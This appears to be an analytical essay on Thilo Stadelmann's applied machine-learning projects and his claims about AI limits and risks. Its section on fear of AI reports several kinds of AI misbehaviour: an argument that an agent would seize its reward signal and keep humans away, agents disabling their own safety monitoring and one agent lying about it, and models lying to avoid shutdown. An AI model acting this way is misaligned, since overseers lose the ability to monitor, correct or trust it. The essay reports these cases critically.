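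General-purpose models can now read music too. In *OmniScore-Bench*, Dai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested twelve vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures) without any special training for the task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, located noteheads and rests with an $F_1$ of 91.0%. The error in transcribing a whole page is the number of edits needed to correct the transcription, divided by the total number of symbols in the transcription and the reference. The lowest error was 12.3% on rendered pages, 18.2% on handwritten ones and 52.3% on printed scans. Reading old prints remains unsolved, though scan quality may explain only part of the difference because the three sets contain different music.

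### A game in which points are rare

The strategy game was a multiplayer business simulation, about as complex as StarCraft or SimCity. The partner wanted a computer opponent that people would enjoy playing against, not necessarily one that always won.

The obvious reward is the score, but a player scores only after a long series of correct decisions. Suppose a point takes ten correct choices in a row, with five options each time. A program that initially acts at random would succeed about once in ten million attempts ($5^{10} \approx 9.8$ million), and until then it would earn zero every time and learn nothing. Stadelmann and colleagues therefore added intermediate rewards for individual actions. In the example, the program would earn a reward for the first correct choice after about five attempts. Both learning methods they tried made faster progress with the added rewards.

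One of these methods was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning all the reward that should follow. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The program then usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

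The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each action directly. If an action turns out better than expected, it becomes more likely. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where $A$ is how much better the action was than expected and $\rho$ is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within a narrow range, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the program gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. This prevents a few lucky games from changing its behaviour too much.

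DQN ran into difficulties as soon as the game became more complex, even without opponents, while PPO was less sensitive. A plausible reason, which the team doesn't test, is the number of actions. An order to attack has to specify a unit and a target, so 10 orders, 20 units and 30 targets would make 6,000 complete actions. DQN takes the maximum over all its estimates, and among thousands of poor estimates some will be far too high by chance, whereas PPO doesn't need that maximum.

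The program relied heavily on hand-written rules. Some chose the unit and the target, so the program had to learn only what kind of order to give. Others blocked actions that the player lacked the resources for. These were crucial to DQN's first satisfactory results, but PPO learned without them. The team also chose by hand which facts about the game to give the program, because a single screen leaves out some information, such as what the player owns.

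The project was unfinished when the paper came out. The paper gives no scores or win rates, and the team was still studying the effect of opponents who act at the same time and change their strategy. The support for the lesson on reward shaping is therefore mostly the team's reported experience. The case is also weak evidence that PPO is the better choice elsewhere, since it concerns one game and one team's implementation.

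### Choosing a method automatically

Someone with a new table of data has to choose a learning method and its hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of trees in a random forest. The sixth project aimed to automate this choice. In words, the task is to find the method and settings with the lowest average error on data held back from training. In symbols, the average error of method $A$ with settings $\lambda$ is

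$$E(A,\lambda) = \frac{e_1(A,\lambda) + \dots + e_K(A,\lambda)}{K}$$

and the best choice is the pair that makes it smallest:

$$(A^*, \lambda^*) = \arg\min_{(A,\,\lambda)} E(A,\lambda)$$

Here $K$ is the number of ways the program splits the data into a training part and a checking part, and $e_k$ is the error on the checking part of split $k$. Each method has its own list of possible settings.

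Trying every combination would take too long, so programs search in different ways. Auto-sklearn starts with whatever worked on similar datasets and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. TPOT imitates evolution by keeping the best 20% of its candidates and altering them at random. The business partner's prototype tried random combinations. Stadelmann and colleagues compared all three on ten datasets, giving each the time that the prototype needed to train 100 models.

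The average test scores were 0.765 for auto-sklearn, 0.750 for TPOT and 0.699 for random search. Two datasets, Helena and Volkert, account for about half of the gap between auto-sklearn and random search. On the Jasmine dataset, random search scored highest, with 0.837 against 0.835 and 0.828 for the other two, but a margin that small could easily be luck. The systems also differed in other ways, such as how they prepared the data, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the more sophisticated search methods contributed.

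Still, the result supports the lesson on simple baselines quite well. Random search is easy to build, gave usable models on most of the datasets, and showed how much a more sophisticated system could improve on it. The partner hoped to achieve that improvement by learning from past projects, but this was also work in progress.

### Do designs tuned on ImageNet suit other pictures?

Engineers also have to choose a network's architecture, including the number and width of its layers. Many take one that did well on ImageNet. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann tested this practice in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021). They drew 500 CNN architectures at random, all needing a similar amount of computation, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. They compared how the architectures ranked on each dataset using Spearman's correlation,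 which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Pictures | Correlation with ImageNet | With a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| Skin lesions | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| Coral reefs | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Cracks in concrete | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | −0.104 | 0.450 |
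| Natural scenes | −0.380 | 0.186 |
| Power lines | −0.436 | 0.294 |
| Average | 0.190 | 0.507 |

Performance on ImageNet predicted performance on insect images very well, but it was misleading for power lines, where some of the best ImageNet architectures did especially badly. The result on concrete images means little, since nearly every network got almost everything right. Shallow networks did best on power lines and natural scenes. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the deeper networks also made more errors on their training images.

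The last column shows a simple remedy, which is to use fewer ImageNet classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas the power-line pictures have two. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet to roughly the number of classes in the other dataset, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Keeping all 1,000 classes but using fewer pictures of each helped much less, so the number of classes seems to matter more than the amount of data. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is still a weak basis for choosing a design.

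The study used fairly small networks and basic training, and its main experiment left out transfer learning, which is very common in practice. When the team repeated the experiment with networks pretrained on ImageNet, the correlation with ImageNet rose most where pretraining helped most. On natural scenes, for example, errors fell sharply and the rankings moved much closer to ImageNet's. Someone who starts with a pretrained network therefore has less reason to worry about its architecture.

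Newer systems rely even more on pretraining. SuperADD, the 2026 inspection method, uses a large existing network without further training, and the models in *OmniScore-Bench* had no special training in reading music. But choosing among trained models raises a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 7.9% at locating noteheads and rests, yet it had the lowest error of the twelve models Dai and colleagues tested on multi-page music.

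## Stadelmann's later public statements about what AI can do

In October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Sommerhalder (2021) interviewed Stadelmann about whether robots would one day care for the elderly (*Herr Stadelmann, werden einst Roboter unsere Alten pflegen?*). Stadelmann said AI couldn't answer his email or empty the dishwasher because both jobs vary too much. He said it was better suited to repetitive work that needs little grasp of context, such as checking contracts or suggesting a diagnosis from a medical image, though a doctor still had to judge which suggestion might apply.

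This was a fair description of AI in 2021, but the explanation was wrong about email. Language models now draft replies to nearly any message, largely because their training text is about as varied as the messages people send.

The dishwasher example is harder to judge. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Stadelmann already thought AI could do this kind of repetitive work in a known place. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result shows how well a robot would cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

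Stadelmann's explanation resembles what his team had learned from customers' unpredictable photographs in the face project, but the link is only an inference from that similarity.

### Limits and forecasts, 2023 and 2024

In *Die Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz*, the slides for an April 2023 talk in Berlin, Stadelmann (2023) attributed three limits of language models to how they work. He argued that they lack a concept of truth because they interpolate between examples, lack circuits for correct logic because they answer instantly, and are hard to bind to rules because they sample their output from probabilities. He illustrated the first limit with a short biography of himself, apparently written by a chatbot, that wrongly placed his doctorate in Stuttgart instead of Marburg.

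The point about instant answers dated fastest. So-called reasoning models now write out intermediate steps, and sometimes revise them, before they answer.

In October 2024, Stadelmann forecast in *Artificial intelligence* that the technology would be greatly refined over the next two years, with "no fundamental leaps". He expected AI agents to become personal assistants but did not expect superintelligence. Those two years have passed, and whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a leap. It was right if he meant a change in the basic method. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026) point out in *AI*, a chapter for a handbook on AI and religion, that reasoning models and agents still predict the next word. Developers have added more computing time, access to tools, and a loop that feeds the model's output back to it.

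It was badly wrong about what AI would be able to do. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Its claim about superintelligence has held so far. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), who had just become much more bullish in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field only by 2030.

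### The argument from statistical models

Stadelmann made his best-known case against fearing AI in a TEDx talk in April 2025. The script, Stadelmann (2025), *How not to fear AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI is the simulation of intelligent behaviour with a computer, by any available means.
2. Its most prominent method fits a function to examples. In a language model, the function gives the probability of the next piece of text given the text so far, $p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, \dots)$.
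3. Such a function has learned what is plausible and has no concept of what is true.
4. It may therefore outperform people on average and still be wrong in any single case.
5. No other principles are in sight, so limitations like this will remain with "GPT 5, 6, 7 et cetera".
6. Since AI works by completely different means from human intelligence, it can extend human abilities but can't replace people.

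His example was an altered version of an old riddle. A surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, a leading reasoning model computed for ten seconds and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the correct answer to the older version, which is all over the web and tests whether people assume that surgeons are men. The model gave the familiar answer although the question contained the right one. Stadelmann expected individual examples to "come and go", so a newer model that solves this riddle doesn't refute him.

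Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, set out the argument more fully for readers without technical training, especially in the military. They fit a curve to 11 slightly inaccurate points from the parabola $y = x^2$. The curve is nearly right where the points are close together, but it departs from the parabola in a wide gap between two points. A deep network is more flexible and could deviate wildly there. Both models would still return a value, with no indication that the input is far from the training data. Developers also can't calculate a model's accuracy in advance, so they have to rely on tests.

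In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, but the site has since become part of a civilian supply operation. The system recognises the pattern correctly, but its recommendation is disastrous. The paper proposes "co-learning labs", in which soldiers and their AI system train together and adapt to each other's weaknesses. The paper also notes that human oversight often fails. People under time pressure approve results without checking them, and sometimes override correct ones.

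In spring 2026, Stadelmann (2026), in *Lernen in komplexen Systemen*, repeated the argument almost unchanged at a symposium on emergency and disaster medicine.

### Explicit links to his own projects

The 2026 paper draws one example from "Deep Learning in the Wild". Suppose an inspection system is right about 95% of image patches and an item consists of 30 patches. The chance of at least one mistake per item is then

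$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 78.5\%$$

and the paper concludes that we should expect a wrong overall result at every use. The figures seem to be illustrative, since the paper introduces the 95% with "say" and the 2018 paper gave no detection rate for the catheters.

The calculation assumes that mistakes on different patches are independent, and that one mistake makes the verdict on the whole item wrong. The second assumption is true only of flawless items. If an item has a scratch in one patch, a false alarm in another patch still gets it rejected. The system passes the item only if it misses the scratch and raises no false alarm elsewhere, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.95^{29}$, or about 1.1%. This system would therefore reject nearly four in five good items and let through about one in ninety bad ones. It would be useless in most factories because it rejects so many good items, which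 is a more specific reason than the paper gives. Baitieva and colleagues found a similar result on real parts, where detectors set to miss few defects cleared only a small share of the good parts.

In *A guide to AI* (2025), Stadelmann lists eleven applications that his centre built with companies, including the newspaper and sheet-music systems from "Deep Learning in the Wild", and says that ChatGPT and similar tools had so far replaced none of them. Tests by Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest that his claim still holds for scans of printed music but is less certain for clean pages.

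The other link is a footnote about a failure in speaker recognition, his original field. Researchers had predicted that better networks would recognise voices in a more human-like way, and later claimed that they did. On closer inspection, the networks had "cheated" by taking the easiest route, and hadn't learned patterns that they could in principle represent. This is decent evidence that the networks he studied could get good results without working the way humans do.

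Stadelmann also presents his group's industrial projects as preparation for his wider views. Premium Speakers advertises a talk in which he reviews the group's industrial results and then, "thus equipped", discusses where AI and humanity are heading.

### Checked proofs and easy questions

Step 4 of the TEDx argument is about a model working alone. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one of every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is

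$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A proof-checking program such as Lean, which verifies every logical step, can then reject the failures. The model is as unreliable as before, but the proof that passes the check is correct.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have machine-checked versions in Lean, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI also proved, with machine checking, how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, according to Andreas Maier (December 2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*.

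These results are hard to reconcile with an analogy that Stadelmann uses in both the talk and the 2026 paper. He compares AI to a DJ, who can remix recordings, and adds in the paper that a DJ could never have produced a new genre such as grunge. If a proof counts as remixing because it only recombines known definitions and rules, then all of mathematics is remixing, and the analogy no longer identifies anything that AI can't do.

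The weak point in the argument is the inference to step 6. Step 1 defines AI by its results and allows any method, so a difference in method can't, on its own, limit the results. Step 3 has also become less accurate, because developers now train models partly by rewarding answers that a program has checked. The trained model is still a probability function, but on tasks with checkable answers, its training favours correct answers over common ones.

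Stadelmann's claims hold up better for tasks where no checker exists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. OpenAI has now reached GPT-6.2, and models still make silly mistakes.

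However, the exam results support his conclusion better than his explanation. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different problem from repeating the answer to a famous riddle. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly.

People can also be right on average and wrong in a given case, so step 4 doesn't distinguish AI from humans without a comparison of how often and how badly each goes wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2024), agree that perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for statistical systems, but they conclude only that such a system is useful as long as it beats the existing alternative.

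The 2026 paper also understates how much a model can indicate about its own errors. It says that AI systems report any result with "optimistic confidence", but the ensemble in Stadelmann's own support-ticket project gave fairly accurate confidence scores. Those scores gave a good idea of how many of its confident answers were wrong, though not which ones.

### How long can an agent work alone?

The chapter by Segessenmann and Stadelmann comes closest to revising Stadelmann's earlier view. They write that agents have reached "unexpected heights of performance", which is more than Stadelmann conceded in 2024 or 2025. In the same passage, they say that errors always remain possible, so long-term autonomy for today's agents "inevitably leads to failure".

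Read literally, this is true of anything with a constant risk of a fatal mistake. An agent that makes such a mistake in 1% of its steps gets through 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. If it notices and repairs 99% of those mistakes, it gets through 95% of the time. How long an agent can work alone depends heavily on how well it catches its own errors, which we have to measure because we can't infer it from the model's statistical nature.

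Current experience is mixed. Willison (2026) describes a project whose developers credited Anthropic's Fable 5 with making a new level of autonomy possible. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, it switched off the insecure features, and the whole product stopped working. Decrypt (October 2026) reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. So AI mostly extends human work there, as Stadelmann said it would, but the remaining 12% or so is a problem for his claim that AI can only extend human work.

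### Fear, worldview and hope

Stadelmann's other main claim is that the idea of AI becoming conscious and exterminating humanity is science fiction and "ridiculous". Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz* quoted him saying this in December 2023. He said he heard no technical or scientific arguments from the pessimists, only arguments based on their worldview.

In the TEDx talk, Stadelmann called this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym that the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a group of philosophies they consider influential in the technology industry, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As he summarized it, its followers regard humans as information processors on decaying hardware and believe that if humans could gain intelligence, machines can too, and will soon surpass us. He said the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most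 powerful AI systems rested purely on this worldview, without "a single technical argument".

The letter's main text consists largely of warnings and rhetorical questions, which gives him some support. But its first footnote cites about a dozen works, several of which contain technical arguments. One of these, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, considers an agent that learns from experience what brings it reward. The agent's data fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward comes from doing the task, and that it comes from whatever signal reaches the agent's sensor. A sufficiently capable agent would have reason to test the second hypothesis and, if it were true, to seize control of the signal and keep humans away from it. The argument depends on several disputable assumptions, but not on consciousness,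 transhumanism or a low opinion of humanity. The footnote also cites a paper Gebru co-wrote on the harms of language models.

Stadelmann's own 2023 slides supply part of a technical case for concern, since they list the difficulty of binding language models to rules as a basic limit that follows from how the models work. Developers have since given such models passwords, tools and long assignments. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Days later the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it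 had no satisfying explanation.

This evidence shows that researchers can study loss of control with experiments and incident records, though not that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, a former sceptic describes dismissing scheming AI as science fiction until tests began to show models lying to avoid being shut down.

Segessenmann and Stadelmann reply to some of this evidence. They argue that it was to be expected that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would write about a "rise of the bots", because the models had been trained on vast amounts of science fiction. That is a good reason to doubt that the agents meant it, but it is less reassuring if an agent with access to real systems acts out the story.

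Stuart Russell is a difficult case for the worldview claim, because Stadelmann calls the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig the definitive one on AI. Russell said in an interview in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that companies should have to prove advanced AI is safe before they build it, and that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. He clearly has technical reasons, even if one disagrees with his remedy.

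Stadelmann has been open that his optimism comes from his Christian faith. In his April 2023 slides, he writes that only faith supplies final arguments in complex times. He told Livenet that a loving God ultimately has good plans for the world, and that believers have "the same scientific right" to spread hope as others have to spread fear. The TEDx talk is less explicit, though its line "I am wonderfully made" echoes Psalm 139. This is consistent of him, and it means that his hope for humanity's future isn't a finding from applied AI. Tracing that hope to Christianity doesn't refute it, any more than tracing a fear to someone's philosophy refutes the fear.

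Stadelmann has since softened the claim. In the 2026 chapter, he concedes that most of the alarming scenarios include some claims about technical progress, but objects that they assume leaps, such as the sudden arrival of human-level general AI, that researchers know no viable way to achieve. This objection is technical and much easier to test than the earlier claim. He also accepts that such AI may arrive eventually, though not suddenly.

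### The risks he accepts

In the October 2024 slides, Stadelmann names two "real risks" of AI. The immediate one is that algorithms subtly manipulate people for profit, so he wants regulators to look at business models. The medium-term one is that people who are intimidated by machines and unable to resist convenience may stop exercising agency over their lives and society.

The TEDx talk concentrates on the second risk. It opens with Garry Kasparov, who in 1997 supposedly mistook a random move that a bug caused in the chess computer Deep Blue for a sign of superior intelligence, and lost the match because he was afraid. The story works as a warning against surrendering too early, but it is poor evidence that the machine's strength was imaginary, because chess programs went on to beat every human player, whether or not the player was afraid. Stadelmann also warns about convenience, since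 someone who lets AI write every essay may never develop the skills and character to use such tools well.

Near the end he divides a typical list of AI risks into two groups. In the first, he calls large-scale job losses exaggerated, dependence on AI tools controllable, and extinction purely hypothetical. He considers the remaining risks real but manageable by technical, social or regulatory means, and cites his group's research on bias in face recognition as an example. It is odd that he puts dependence in the first group, because minutes earlier he had presented giving in to convenience as one of only two ways to lose to AI.

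The 2026 paper also warns that software vendors, or the engineers who prepare training data, could gain influence over military decisions. Segessenmann and Stadelmann expect that even highly autonomous systems would concentrate power in the hands of the people who control them. This assumes that somebody stays in control, which the pessimists dispute.

In 2025 he published a three-page article, *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, in *Public Money & Management*. The 2026 chapter cites it as an example of the "evidence-based stance" that adoption will take time and that current technology is still very limited. The claim about adoption has held up better than the claim about the technology's limits.

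His view of AI as a mere tool has changed more. In 2023 he called it a neutral technology, and in 2024 he said it was a tool and not a personal counterpart. The 2026 chapter rejects the idea of neutral tools and grants AI "its own form of agency", in the limited sense that it changes how people see themselves and the world. He has also started to work on this in practice. ZHAW lists a May 2026 conference paper on "pro-human AI design", with preliminary results, and Premium Speakers now offers a talk on building AI systems that measurably strengthen people's abilities instead of eroding them.
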